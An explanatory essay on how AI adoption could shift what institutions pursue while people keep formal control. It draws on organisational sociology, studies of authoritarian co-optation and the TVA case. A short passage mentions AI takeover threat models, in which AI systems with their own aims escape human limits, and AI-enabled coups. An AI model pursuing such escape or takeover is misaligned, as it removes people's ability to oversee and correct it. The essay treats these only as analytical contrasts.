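# How AI could change what institutions pursue while people formally stay in charge

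## What does it mean for an institution's goals to change while people stay in charge?

An institution is a lasting organisation, or a set of public bodies, with recognised authority and a stated purpose, such as a government agency, a company, a political party or a whole state. People usually judge who runs an institution by who has the legal power to make, approve and reverse its decisions. The people with that power can keep it even as the institution comes to pursue something else. This has long been possible, but the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through offices and ministries gives it a new cause. No established field studies AI and this kind of institutional change together. AI researchers have mostly written about people losing control of machines. Sociologists and political scientists have written about institutions that drift from their purposes, and about co-optation,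 in which an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to itself. Most of the evidence about institutions comes from their work and predates modern AI.

In a case that involved no AI, Broward County, Florida, completed 598 proceedings in 1993 to decide whether an elderly or disabled person was still legally competent. Three court-appointed experts examined each person. For the same examination, a psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. The person's court-appointed lawyer earned $325 if the client was found incapacitated and $175 if not. Of the 598 proceedings, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) uses the case to show how pay can favour the error that everyone says they want to avoid. Courts with the proper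 authority still issued every verdict, and nobody had repealed the purpose of the hearings, so someone who read only the statute would have had little reason to ask about the fees. The 570 verdicts are weaker evidence of the fees' influence than they seem, since families may bring mostly clear cases, and Kerr gives no rate for a county that pays a flat fee.

### Official goals and operative goals

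The terms "official goals" and "operative goals" come from the American sociologist Charles Perrow's 1961 article *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations*. Official goals are the purposes an institution states in its laws, charter or public reports. Perrow called them "purposely vague and general", in a passage that Kerr quotes, because they don't specify which of many routes to take or which goal gives way when two conflict. Operative goals are the ends an institution actually pursues, as shown by its operating policies. Kerr's example is the claim that all Americans are entitled to health care. Hardly anyone objects to that as an official goal, but people start to object once it becomes an operative goal, which has to specify where the money will come from and what will go unfunded as a result.

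Perrow's 1968 entry on goals in Blau, Perrow and colleagues' *Organizations*, a set of encyclopedia articles, summarises the case of a general hospital whose official statements and effective policies diverged. As technology and patients' demands changed, control of the hospital passed from its trustees to its doctors, and later from the doctors to administrators. Its policies changed sharply, but its official statements changed only gradually and didn't reflect most of the shift. The hospital moved away from poor Jewish patients and towards middle-class patients, both Jewish and gentile. It also favoured research at the expense of teaching and began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals through its programmes, which it had previously avoided doing.

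The 1961 article also offers an explanation of how operative goals are set. An organisation has to raise capital, win legitimacy, find skills and coordinate its work. Its technology and stage of growth determine which of these tasks matters most. The group that handles that task gains power, and its power determines the range of operative goals. Perrow's main illustration was the voluntary hospital, so applying the argument to AI is an inference, though a reasonable one.

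If official statements are a poor guide to an institution's operative goals, an observer can start with its budgets. Rewards are also informative but harder to interpret. Kerr describes the claims division of a large insurance company that wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Because underpaid customers complained and overpaid ones mostly didn't, new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company also hoped for good performance, but its annual raises rewarded attendance. Raises ranged from 3 percent for gross negligence to 5 percent for outstanding work, with nearly everyone getting 4, while an employee who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole raise.

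Attendance may not have been the organisation's operative goal, since its managers may have just designed a bad scheme. Kerr also allows for hypocrisy, where people deplore a behaviour that they privately want. A reward scheme is much better evidence of a goal if managers keep it after learning what it produces than if nobody has examined it.

An organisation's choices under strain may be even better evidence of its goals, because they show what it will give up. Perrow's entry in Blau and colleagues gives two examples. The Townsend organisation, which campaigned for older Americans, accepted a shift from political action to recreation when it was already dying. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union could have revived its older, broader welfare work after Prohibition was repealed, but it stuck to temperance and kept shrinking.

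Perrow was not confident that any of this could be made rigorous. Every end is also a means to some further end, so whether a goal seems to have changed depends on which end an observer examines. He called this a "nearly insuperable problem for goal analysis". The best available response is to choose in advance a purpose that the statute or charter names, identify the records that would show whether the institution pursues it, and compare those records over a long period. A long period is needed because organisations often attend to their goals in turn, so a year's change of emphasis may not mean that the goals have changed.

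### Four conditions for a goal shift

Formal control is people's legal or official authority to make, approve and reverse an institution's decisions. Effective control is their practical ability to choose the institution's goals and get them carried out. The leaders of the payments company Klarna had both in a case described in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, slowed its hiring, and then saw service quality fall, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and committed the company to rehiring. He had the authority to reverse the policy, but it would have had little effect if he hadn't noticed the problem, cared about it and been able to find staff.

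A goal shift is a large and lasting change in operative goals that nobody with authority chose as such, while formal control stays in place. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The institution's operative goals change substantially, and the change lasts.
2. AI-driven pressure is one of the causes. This means any incentive or dependence that makes it costly for the institution not to adopt AI, or not to adapt to it.
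3. The same offices keep the authority to decide and to reverse.
4. No authorised decision chose the new goals as such.

The words "as such" matter because officials make decisions all the time during a goal shift: they sign contracts, approve targets and accept recommendations. Chin and colleagues describe one way a shift could happen. An organisation takes strategic advice from AI systems whose designers have tuned them to measurable short-term results such as revenue growth or market share, and its stated objectives move away from its values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". Their evidence is thin. They cite a consultancy that charges $900 an hour to help companies with AI strategy, which shows that companies buy such help but not whether any client's goals changed. They also use "goal shift" much more broadly than the four conditions allow, for any gradual change in the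 priorities of a person or group, including a research community that slides from doing good research to maximising its number of publications.

Suppose a government fears falling behind in AI, so a minister publishes an instruction ordering an environmental agency to put permits for data centres ahead of protecting rivers. The change is large, AI-driven pressure caused it, and the same offices remain in charge. It is still not a goal shift, because someone with the authority to choose the new goal chose it, and voters know who is responsible.

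Now suppose the agency had already been working this way for three years, and the instruction only changed the official policy to match. Those three years were a goal shift, which ended when the instruction made it policy. The definition is weakest if the minister knew all along and said nothing. One reason to count that case as a goal shift is that silence is not a decision anyone can date or appeal against, but someone who thinks tacit consent is consent will disagree.

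A budget cut is harder to classify. Suppose a parliament cuts a labour inspectorate's funds by a third. The inspectors stop making unannounced visits and only answer complaints, and ten years later hardly anyone there remembers working differently. Prevention is no longer an operative goal, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should stop being one. If AI played no part, this is ordinary institutional drift. If the finance ministry justified the cut by the savings it expected from AI software, the case counts as AI changing the institution's goals, even though the inspectors' working day is the same. The distinction doesn't matter to a worker who has lost the protection, but without it every underfunded public service would count as evidence about AI.

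The third case is real. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. The Salk vaccine, which came out of research the foundation had paid for, was licensed on 12 April 1955, and within a few years polio had almost disappeared from the United States. The foundation still had a large body of volunteers, but it had largely achieved its original aim. The sociologist David Sills discussed its situation in *The Volunteers* (1957), using Robert Merton's idea of a "succession of goals", in which an organisation takes up a new aim once the old one has gone.

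The succession came on 22 July 1958, when the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, told a press conference at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York that the new mission was to prevent birth defects. The March of Dimes, as the charity is now known, writes in its own history that he had spent five years preparing the move through careful study and opinion polls. The process may have been less orderly. In an oral history at Columbia University, an interviewee recalls press reports from the day of the vaccine announcement that O'Connor was considering mental health, before he settled on arthritis and birth defects. In both accounts, the leaders compared options and chose among them. They did so publicly, and Time's *Medicine* pages reported the new name and wider aims that week.

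The foundation changed its goals substantially and permanently under the same president, but this was not a goal shift, because the new goals came from an authorised decision and AI had nothing to do with it. Perrow, in Blau and colleagues, doubts that the goal changed at all. If the foundation's real goal was research on disease, its own survival, or keeping its top executives in prestigious positions, then O'Connor changed only the means. Perrow's own hospital case is a closer model for a goal shift. There, the operative goals changed before the official statements did, whereas O'Connor announced the new purpose first and then rebuilt the organisation around it.

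### Is a goal shift a loss of control?

Many writers on AI would not call it a loss of control when an institution's goals change while people stay in charge. In the literature that Chin and colleagues survey, the phrase usually refers to capable AI systems that have goals at odds with human ones and escape the limits people set for them. Somani and colleagues (2025), whom they quote, describe situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". In this sense, a benefits office that sorts applications with AI software has not lost control if the software does exactly what the contract specifies and an official could switch it off.

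Chin and colleagues object that writers in this literature seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not certain to be met anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not give anyone control over the sunrise. They treat command over a particular machine or person as secondary. A delivery company controls its deliveries if it can set a goal for them and reliably meet it, even though it does not steer its drivers' trucks.

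On this account, control has four requirements, and the benefits office could fail any of them. Suppose the law requires it to pay everyone who is entitled. First, its leaders must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop making sense. Second, they need a working control loop, in which they sense what is going on, decide what to do, intervene, and sense again. If their dashboard counts closed files but leaves out wrongful refusals, the loop breaks at the sensing stage. Third, they need enough variety of response, the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for the capacity to handle the full range of problems that arise, as fast as they arise. An office that has let its experienced caseworkers go may be unable to get through a week's claims without the software, whatever its rules permit. Fourth, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. If teams work to close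 files, and closing files no longer gets money to the people entitled to it, every team can hit its target while the office fails at its purpose. Chin and colleagues count this as lost control.

That describes a goal shift fairly exactly. By their definition, then, a goal shift is a loss of control, because the people with formal authority no longer control the official goal. This can happen without any AI system gaining control.

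Some notation from the same paper helps show how deep the loss goes. Chin and colleagues write control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably reach it. The function returns "no" for the goal of paying everyone entitled and the office as it now runs. But they also describe a weaker sense of control, in which someone controls a goal if the function would return "yes" for some available system. The same office with its caseworkers rehired might be such a system. If so, its leaders can regain effective control once they notice the problem. If no such system is available any more, they have only formal control.

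One reasonable objection to defining control this way is that the definition is broad. A skidding truck, a comatose patient and a bank whose staff open fake accounts to meet a sales target all count as losses of control. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that such losses have existed for a long time. But readers then can't tell from the phrase how serious a loss is, so it is clearer to say who has lost effective control, and of which goal.

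The other, more radical objection comes from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that nobody controls a political system in the first place and that outsiders can only disturb it. If they are right, there was never any control to lose. Chin and colleagues answer that their own idea of control is close to what these critics recommend in its place, such as watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands. That answer is good enough for institutions, because an inspectorate that responds when its minister changes course differs from one that does not, even if neither works like a machine.

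Goal shifts also differ from AI takeovers and deliberate seizures of power. In an AI takeover, AI systems with their own aims gain power that people did not mean to give them and cannot take back, whereas the software in a goal shift may have no aims at all. In a deliberate seizure of power, somebody wants and plans the result. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company might use AI systems loyal only to them to take over a country. Goal shifts more closely resemble gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. But that hypothesis is about whole societies, while a goal shift can happen in a single office. A goal shift also need not involve an incident, meaning a distinct event in which an AI system causes or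 nearly causes harm.

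## How do regimes absorb pressure without giving up power?

King Hussein of Jordan gave the Muslim Brotherhood, a moderate Islamic group, influence over education and social policy in return for its cooperation with his regime. Edward Gierek, Poland's former communist leader, said in a 1990 interview that he had intended to give Catholic deputies a quarter of the seats in parliament to broaden the government's base. *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (Gandhi and Przeworski, 2007) uses both cases to explain why rulers who could repress their opponents often co-opt them instead. The paper is about dictatorships, not AI, but it is relevant to goal shifts because it explains how a ruler can stay in office while other people gain a say over policy.

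Part of the explanation is that force is expensive and works badly on some targets. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, whom Gandhi and Przeworski quote, observed that Latin America's military governments could concentrate on so-called subversive groups but were less effective at controlling the universities or even their own bureaucracies. Rulers also want people to work, save and share what they know. A government that needs loans from bankers and research from scientists will struggle to get them by force, although one that lives on mineral exports has less need for such cooperation.

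### Three pillars of stability

*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation, repression and co-optation, each of which addresses a different threat. Legitimation is the support, or at least the toleration, of ordinary citizens who might otherwise rise up. A regime can get it from ideology or religion, or by delivering growth and public order. Repression targets organised opponents, and ranges from jailing their leaders to denying people jobs and education. Co-optation ties members of the elite who might otherwise defect, especially in the army and business, to the rulers through parties and parliaments or through patronage and corruption.

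Gerschewski limits co-optation to elites and treats benefits for the wider population as a way of winning support. Gandhi and Przeworski also apply the word to opposition groups in society, which is closer to how the sociologist Philip Selznick used it for organisations. The wider sense is more useful for studying how goals change, because a general may be content with a share of the money, while a religious movement is more likely to want a say in what schools teach.

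Repression also makes it harder for rulers to learn what people think of them. In a later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski says that autocrats who create certainty at one level create uncertainty at another. The book cites a report sent home in 1967 by an East German official stationed in North Korea, describing an election there. The polling booth contained an unsharpened pencil. When an older woman asked politely what she should do with her ballot paper, someone led her rudely to the box and made her drop it in. The regime got her vote but did not find out what she thought of her rulers.

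The pillars take time to build, and Gerschewski describes three processes that strengthen them. The most common is exogenous reinforcement, in which the regime maintains a pillar with resources from elsewhere. The pillar falls if the regime runs out of money or power. The regime therefore has to keep paying its supporters, which presumably gives them some leverage over it.

Self-reinforcement is rarer. It requires increasing returns, so that each step makes the next one easier or more effective. Gerschewski's example for co-optation is the Burmese junta, which got better at managing its officers over two decades. It collected incriminating evidence on them in case it needed to discipline them. It also reserved a separate domain for each officer, which gave them enough benefits to stay loyal without letting any of them grow too powerful.

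In the third process, reciprocal reinforcement, the pillars strengthen one another. Co-opting an ambitious politician deprives the opposition of a possible leader, and repression makes it riskier for someone else to take that role. A popular regime can also win over elites more easily. The link between repression and legitimation is the weakest, because violence can reduce support for a regime, which may then resort to more violence.

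Gerschewski offered his cases as illustrations, and other researchers tested the pillars. Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant found in 2014 that the pillars explained little about which competitive autocracies survived. In *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies*, Schneider and Maerz (2017) reanalyzed the same data, which covered elections in authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2009. They used fuzzy-set Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which scores how far each case belongs to a category, such as strongly repressive regimes, and then searches for combinations of categories that regularly go with an outcome. They found the pillars "causally irrelevant" in isolation. Two combinations did identify stable regimes, and they differed mainly in how the regimes justified their rule.

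The same analysis did poorly at explaining why autocracies break down, so a missing pillar is not a reliable sign that a regime is about to fall. The data also cover only autocracies that hold elections, and closed dictatorships may differ. Gerschewski (2017) accepted much of this in a reply, calling the pillars a heuristic and sympathising with the emphasis on combinations. Co-optation on its own therefore probably doesn't keep a regime in power, and studying it separately, as Gandhi and Przeworski largely do, makes it hard to tell how much of a ruler's survival it explains.

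### What dictators trade in a legislature

In Gandhi and Przeworski's (2006) model, a dictator may need cooperation to generate rents, the income that comes with holding power, and may also face a threat of rebellion. The dictator can respond by making policy concessions or sharing the rents. A dictator who needs more cooperation makes more policy concessions but shares fewer rents. When the threat of rebellion is greater, the dictator makes more concessions and also shares more rents.

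A dictator can give money and privileges directly to particular people without passing a law, but a policy concession has to become a rule, so the ruler and the groups seeking it need somewhere to negotiate. Gandhi and Przeworski (2007) argue that legislatures suit this well. The ruler decides who gets in, and groups can state their demands without appearing to resist. They can also reach compromises with little public scrutiny before the government publishes the result as law.

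A single ruling party helps absorb pressure by offering careers and patronage to people willing to collaborate, and by giving some groups the standing to make demands. If the opposition sees a real chance of overthrowing the ruler, that may not be enough, and the ruler has to let independent parties into the legislature.

This carries some risk. Brazil's military rulers set up a party they expected to support them and an official opposition party. In 1967 and 1968 the two parties rejected a tax bill and a trade bill, and they refused to lift the immunity of a member the military wanted to prosecute for insulting the armed forces. Gandhi and Przeworski regard Brazil as an exception, since autocrats get more than 96 percent of their initiatives through their legislatures. They see the figure as a sign of how thoroughly such legislatures tame the opposition, but concede that it leaves out changes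 made before a bill reaches the floor. Some rulers may win these votes because they have already put the opposition's demands into the bill.

### Do legislatures keep dictators in office?

To test their theory, Gandhi and Przeworski gathered data on authoritarian rulers in 139 countries from 1946 to 1996. For each year, they scored a country 0 if no party had a role in legislation, 1 if a single party did, and 2 if the legislature contained more than one independent party. They estimated the score that each ruler's situation called for, using three signs of a strong opposition: parties inherited from the previous ruler, frequent past changes of leader, and a high proportion of democracies among other countries. On their account, a ruler who scored below the estimate had conceded too little.

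The study compares 354 completed periods of rule. The 79 rulers who conceded too little lasted an average of 3.30 years, while those who conceded at least enough lasted 8.38. Within the second group, rulers who conceded more than the estimated amount needed lasted 9.36 years on average, compared with 6.88 for those who conceded just that amount.

The data fit a second prediction less well. If the right concession neutralises the threat, rulers who make it should last about equally long, however strong their opponents are. But those who rightly had no parties lasted 6.34 years, those who rightly had one lasted 9.13, and those who rightly had several lasted 5.28. Gandhi and Przeworski call the advantage of single-party rulers statistically significant, but the 2.79-year lead over rulers without parties has a standard error of 2.11, which is too large to support that. They suggest that single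 parties might help rulers fine-tune concessions, coerce people or settle quarrels within the elite, but they do not settle the question.

The difference in years in power is better established than its cause. Legislatures may not keep rulers in power; strong rulers may just be more likely to create them. A secure dictator can safely open a parliament, while one whose colleagues are already plotting against him may never do so. Gandhi and Przeworski's comparison depends on assuming that rulers who allowed too few parties made a mistake. They argue that if these rulers had chosen well, for reasons researchers can't see, they would have lasted as long as the others. That addresses the possibility that rulers had good hidden reasons for their choice, but it doesn't rule out that they would have lost power soon whatever they chose.

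Some of those rulers may be among the 22 in Gandhi and Przeworski's shortest-lived group, who should have had several parties, according to the estimate, but had none. They lasted 1.86 years on average. Because inherited parties push the estimate up, an officer who overthrew a multiparty government and suspended its parliament could easily fall into this group. Gandhi and Przeworski note that soldiers often take power as "guardians" who don't intend to rule permanently. If an officer always planned to leave after two years, the missing parliament did not shorten his rule.

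The study also assumes that threats from within the elite are independent of threats from society. This is doubtful, since generals may well move against a ruler when crowds are already in the streets.

Other researchers question the role of the institutions themselves. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions help a ruler and his allies share power only while the allies could credibly rebel, and that rulers abandon them when the balance of power shifts markedly in their favour. If so, some of the strongest rulers would have no working legislature, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Pepinsky (2014), in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, sets out two lines of theory in which such institutions merely reflect deeper political and economic relations. On that view, the king's bargain with the Brotherhood reflects the Brotherhood's strength,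 and the two sides only used parliament to record it.

Legislatures are associated with longer rule, but nobody has shown how much of the extra time they cause.

### A bargaining example

An invented example illustrates how far policy can move without a change of ruler. Suppose policy lies on a line from 0 to 1. The ruler wants 0 and a rival group wants 1. If the group revolts, it succeeds with probability *p* and sets policy at 1. If it fails, policy stays at 0. Revolt costs the group *c* whether it wins or loses, so the expected value of revolting is

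*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *c* = *p* − *c*.

The group accepts any policy of at least *p* − *c*. The ruler wants the lowest possible policy and so offers *p* − *c*, or 0 if *p* is smaller than *c*.

Let *c* be 0.1. When a revolt has a 40 percent chance of success, the ruler sets policy at 0.3. If the chance rises to 70 percent, the ruler has to move policy to 0.6. Nobody has revolted and the ruler's legal powers are unchanged, but policy is now closer to what the group wants than to what the ruler wants. The ruler still prefers this to a revolt, which would put policy at 0.7 on average and would probably end the reign. This case does not meet all four conditions for a goal shift, because the ruler knowingly chose the new policy and AI had no part in it.

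The result depends on several assumptions. The group acts as one, values every step along the line equally, and cares only about the average result of a gamble. Both sides know *p* and *c*. The ruler makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, always keeps promises, and can offer only policy. The ruler also can't change the odds or the cost of a revolt.

If we relax these assumptions, the ruler might also use money or repression. If the ruler gave the group money that it valued at 0.2, policy would need to move only to 0.4 when *p* is 0.7. Repression that raised the cost of revolt from 0.1 to 0.4 would bring policy back to 0.3, although the ruler would have to pay for the repression. A regime that co-opts people with money rather than policy can therefore keep its aims largely unchanged.

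The assumption that the ruler keeps promises is harder to defend. Suppose the group believes there is an 80 percent chance that the ruler will keep the promise, and that otherwise policy will return to 0. With *p* at 0.7, the group now needs a promise of 0.75 instead of 0.6. If it believes the chance is only 50 percent, it needs a promise of 1.2, which is beyond the end of the line. The group then revolts, even though both sides would have preferred a bargain they could rely on. A legislature may help if it makes concessions harder to withdraw. But Boix and Svolik's argument also applies here, because a ruler whose opponents have become weaker has a reason to take back both the concession and the legislature.

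*The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, by Olofsgård, Desai and Yousef, models this kind of bargain more fully. In its game, an autocrat facing the threat of insurrection bargains with a representative citizen, and the outcome determines both economic transfers and political influence.

### Legal power and actual power

Formal rules can also change while policy stays the same, the reverse of the bargaining example. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes *de jure* power, which political institutions allocate, from *de facto* power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. A reform can give citizens more *de jure* power while an elite offsets it with more *de facto* power, for example by bribing officials or capturing political parties.

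Their model contains a small elite and many more citizens, who compete for power in every period. The elite's power depends on how much its members spend on getting it. The citizens' power depends on their own spending, on how well they happen to organise, which is random, and on a fixed bonus if the country is a democracy. Whichever side has more power chooses the economic rules for the current period and the political system for the next one. The elite wants rules that hold wages down, and the citizens want a competitive labour market.

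Only the elite spends to gain power, because each member of a small elite gains much more from low wages across a large population than each citizen gains from preventing them. Members of the elite keep spending until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. If spending buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, they stop at the same advantage over the citizens in both, so in a democracy they spend exactly enough extra to cancel the power bonus that democracy gives citizens. Suppose the bonus is 50 units of power, the elite has 100 members, and each unit of spending buys one unit of power. Each member then spends an extra half unit, and the chance of low-wage rules is the same as under dictatorship.

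Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, and it holds only under certain conditions. If spending buys less power in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of the citizens' gain. If the democratic bonus is large enough, the elite may give up trying to win, and democracy can then become permanent. Formal rules therefore matter a good deal in the model, though changing them doesn't guarantee a change in policy. In an extended version, where political systems are harder to change than economic rules, the model can produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which democracy survives but economic rules keep favouring the elite.

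The model's main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, slavery ended and former slaves gained the vote, but the South largely kept its system of big plantations and cheap, uneducated labour. Landowners and their allies restricted workers' movement, took away their votes, and used intimidation and lynching. The region stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. This history fits the model but doesn't test it. Taking away people's votes also changed who held legal power, so the old economy survived partly because the formal rules changed back, not purely because actual power defeated legal power.

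Applying research on dictatorships and planters to a government agency or a company takes some care. Gerschewski thinks democracies may also have to manage the people, the opposition and the elite, but he says this would need a separate theory. An agency head who faces a powerful supplier is not facing a revolt, but the two situations could involve the same kind of bargain, in which a group without formal authority can cause harm and the person with authority adjusts policy to avoid it.

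If that structure carries over, survival in office is a poor guide to whose aims policy serves. Gandhi and Przeworski measured how long rulers lasted and whether parties sat in their legislatures. They reasoned that if the legislatures helped rulers survive, policy compromises must have followed, but they did not measure those compromises. In the bargaining example, a ruler who sets policy at 0.3 and one who sets it at 0.6 both stay in office, face no revolt and sign every law, so comparing only their years in power would show no difference. Measuring how much King Hussein conceded would require comparing what Jordan's schools taught before and after his bargain with the Brotherhood.

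## When does absorbing pressure change what an institution pursues?

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick did the laborious work of comparing policy before and after a bargain at an American public agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The book gave co-optation its standard definition, taking in outsiders to avert a threat, and Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, noted that the term had already spread well beyond sociology. The definition leaves open whether the newcomers change the organisation's policies or sit on a committee and change nothing.

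### A federal agency and its farm partners

Congress created the TVA in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River basin, where floods were frequent and income per head was about half the national average. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, an essay on the agency's early years, describes a broad mandate that included controlling floods, supplying electricity, fighting malaria and reversing soil erosion. The TVA was a public corporation outside every government department, and President Franklin Roosevelt chose its first three directors himself.

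The TVA had powerful opponents. Private electricity companies fought it in court. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, tried to take over its work, and other agencies wanted its soil conservation programme or its parks. In the valley, it was a federal agency that flooded farmland and moved families to build dams, and landowners and local officials could have made its work very difficult.

The TVA also had no network of farm advisers, but the land-grant colleges did. Congress had endowed these state colleges in the nineteenth century to teach subjects such as agriculture and engineering. The county agents in their extension services advised farmers and had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. The TVA left much of its farm programme to the colleges. It made fertiliser at a former munitions site in Muscle Shoals, Alabama,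 and the extension services used demonstration farms to show people how to apply it. Harcourt Morgan, the TVA director who took charge of agriculture, had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant institution.

Selznick then looked at what the TVA did on questions that had little to do with fertiliser. The clearest change was in its land policy. At first, the agency bought a broad strip of land around its reservoirs, which let it plant trees, limit erosion and keep the shore open for recreation. It also meant the public would benefit if a new lake raised the value of the surrounding land. The TVA's agricultural staff, who had close links to the colleges, objected to taking farmland out of private hands. They won, and the agency began to buy much less land.

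The TVA's farm officials also sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to tenants and poor farmers, and the Soil Conservation Service, which threatened the county agents' position by working with farmers directly. Tenants and Black farmers had little influence over the extension services and got little from the programme.

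In return, the TVA gained allies who could defend its dams and its electricity programme in Congress. In Selznick's account, the agency needed these allies' help and gradually adopted their views about land and poor farmers, without anyone taking a bribe.

The evidence on land is the most convincing because Selznick could compare the later policy with an earlier one. But buying less land was also cheaper, and a board short of money might have done the same without pressure from the colleges. The TVA did buy large areas of steep land to protect its reservoirs, and replanted those that had lost their trees. Farm interests had little reason to object because this land was unsuited to farming, so the exception fits Selznick's explanation fairly well.

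### Sharing the work or sharing the decisions

Selznick distinguished between formal and informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly gives outsiders positions, contracts or seats on committees. The outsiders take on some of the work and responsibility and make the organisation look more legitimate, but the same people as before make the important decisions. In informal co-optation, the organisation adjusts its policies to suit a group that could otherwise harm it. It has good reason to keep this quiet, because a public body loses standing if it admits that a private interest helps set its policy.

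The TVA's electric cooperatives are close to the formal kind. Farmers owned the local networks that carried the TVA's electricity to their homes, and Asterisk describes meetings at which thousands of them debated how to run the grid. Members had real choices to make, but they had to make them within the firm standards the TVA set for the cooperatives' accounts and for wholesale rates.

The colleges' agreements with the TVA were public, and David Lilienthal, another of the original directors, was proud of the agency's work with local institutions. In *Democracy on the March* (1944), he described the TVA as a way for ordinary people to take part in developing their region. Asterisk considers the book partly propaganda that passed off political compromises as high principles. The farm programme gave the colleges a recognised role in teaching people to use fertiliser, but they also influenced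 decisions about who should own the shoreline, in which they had no recognised role.

One partner can therefore be co-opted in both ways at once. To tell the two apart, an observer could list the matters on which an agreement gives the partner a say, then check whether decisions on other matters also start to follow the partner's preferences. If they do, the institution is probably sharing power as well as work.

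### Colignon's objection

The sociologist Richard Colignon thinks Selznick's account leaves out the people who fought over what the TVA should be. Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) retells the agency's early history as one of open conflict and "ruthless domination". He criticizes Selznick for describing the "smooth seamless adaptations of seemingly peopleless organizations" (quoted in Rachel Parker-Gwin's 1998 review of the book).

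The conflict began before the TVA existed. According to Parker-Gwin's summary, its supporters formed two camps. Social planners, based at Columbia University, wanted a strong state and central economic planning. Antimonopolists, many of whom had studied under Felix Frankfurter at Harvard Law School, saw business as the enemy and wanted competition and decentralisation. Congress passed an ambiguous act that satisfied neither camp and left the directors to fight over its meaning.

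Arthur Morgan, the first chairman and no relation of Harcourt Morgan, was a planner who wanted to use the basin's natural resources to improve people's social and economic welfare. Lilienthal was an antimonopolist whose priority was electric power. He fought both the chairman and Wendell Willkie, the president of a large private utility, over who would supply the region's electricity and at what price. Roosevelt eventually removed Arthur Morgan from the board, and the TVA bought out Willkie's business in the area. Lilienthal was skilled and had powerful friends in Congress, but favourable Supreme Court decisions and a changing economy also helped him. On Colignon's account, the result could easily have been different.

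Selznick's finding that the TVA moved towards the colleges' position on land still holds, but this criticism weakens his explanation for it. If the agency had to adapt to its surroundings, it should not have mattered much who its directors were. But Harcourt Morgan had authority over agriculture from early on and often sided with Lilienthal against the chairman, so the colleges' influence came partly from a presidential appointment and a two-to-one majority on the board. A different board, facing the same landowners and the same Congress, might have conceded less.

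The TVA's directors argued in public about whether to put electricity first, the president removed the director who lost, and Congress then investigated the agency. This was close to an authorised choice of goals, so it is a weaker example of a goal shift than the TVA's retreat from public land ownership. That retreat came about through narrower decisions on how much land to buy, though even there some directors knew what they were giving up.

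### Four kinds of gradual change

Selznick's case is one example of how institutions can change a great deal without a revolution or a new constitution. Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) sorts such changes into four kinds, according to what happens to the rules.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly. In China, market institutions developed in competition with state-controlled ones, which weakened as more people moved to the market.

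Layering means adding new rules while the old ones stay in force, as happened with the British House of Lords. In 1900 it was a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, and the new Labour Party wanted to abolish it. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. The chamber has since become a significant defender of civil liberties. Parliament authorised every step, but probably no one in 1911 was aiming for that result.

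Drift occurs when rules stay the same but their effects change because the world around them has changed. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) uses the idea to challenge a common view that the American welfare state survived the late twentieth century largely intact. He agrees that most public programmes resisted cuts. But jobs became less secure, more families had a single parent, and workers with few skills earned less, so the programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks that people faced.

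Suppose temporary lay-offs cause 80 of every 100 serious losses of income, and a law insures workers against them. Thirty years later, temporary lay-offs cause only 50 of every 100, and divorce and permanent job loss cause most of the rest. Officials still pay every valid claim, but the insurance now covers half of serious losses instead of four-fifths. Checking only whether officials follow the law would not reveal this drop in coverage.

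Drift is sometimes deliberate. In 1974, Congress passed ERISA, a law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause stopped states from regulating health plans that employers financed directly. Until then, states had been the only regulators of private health insurance, and most plans spread medical risks across many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans. As more Americans lost coverage, the clause limited what states could do in response. To keep this arrangement, employers only had to prevent Congress from revising the law, which they did fairly easily. The clause itself was a formal change, so only what happened afterward counts as drift.

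The fourth kind is conversion, in which people put existing rules to a new use. The Young Men's Christian Association began with a mainly religious mission. As society became more secular, new leaders gradually turned it into a broader community organisation. Mahoney and Thelen also cite Selznick's book in their discussion of conversion, which describes new supporters entering an institution and using it for their own ends.

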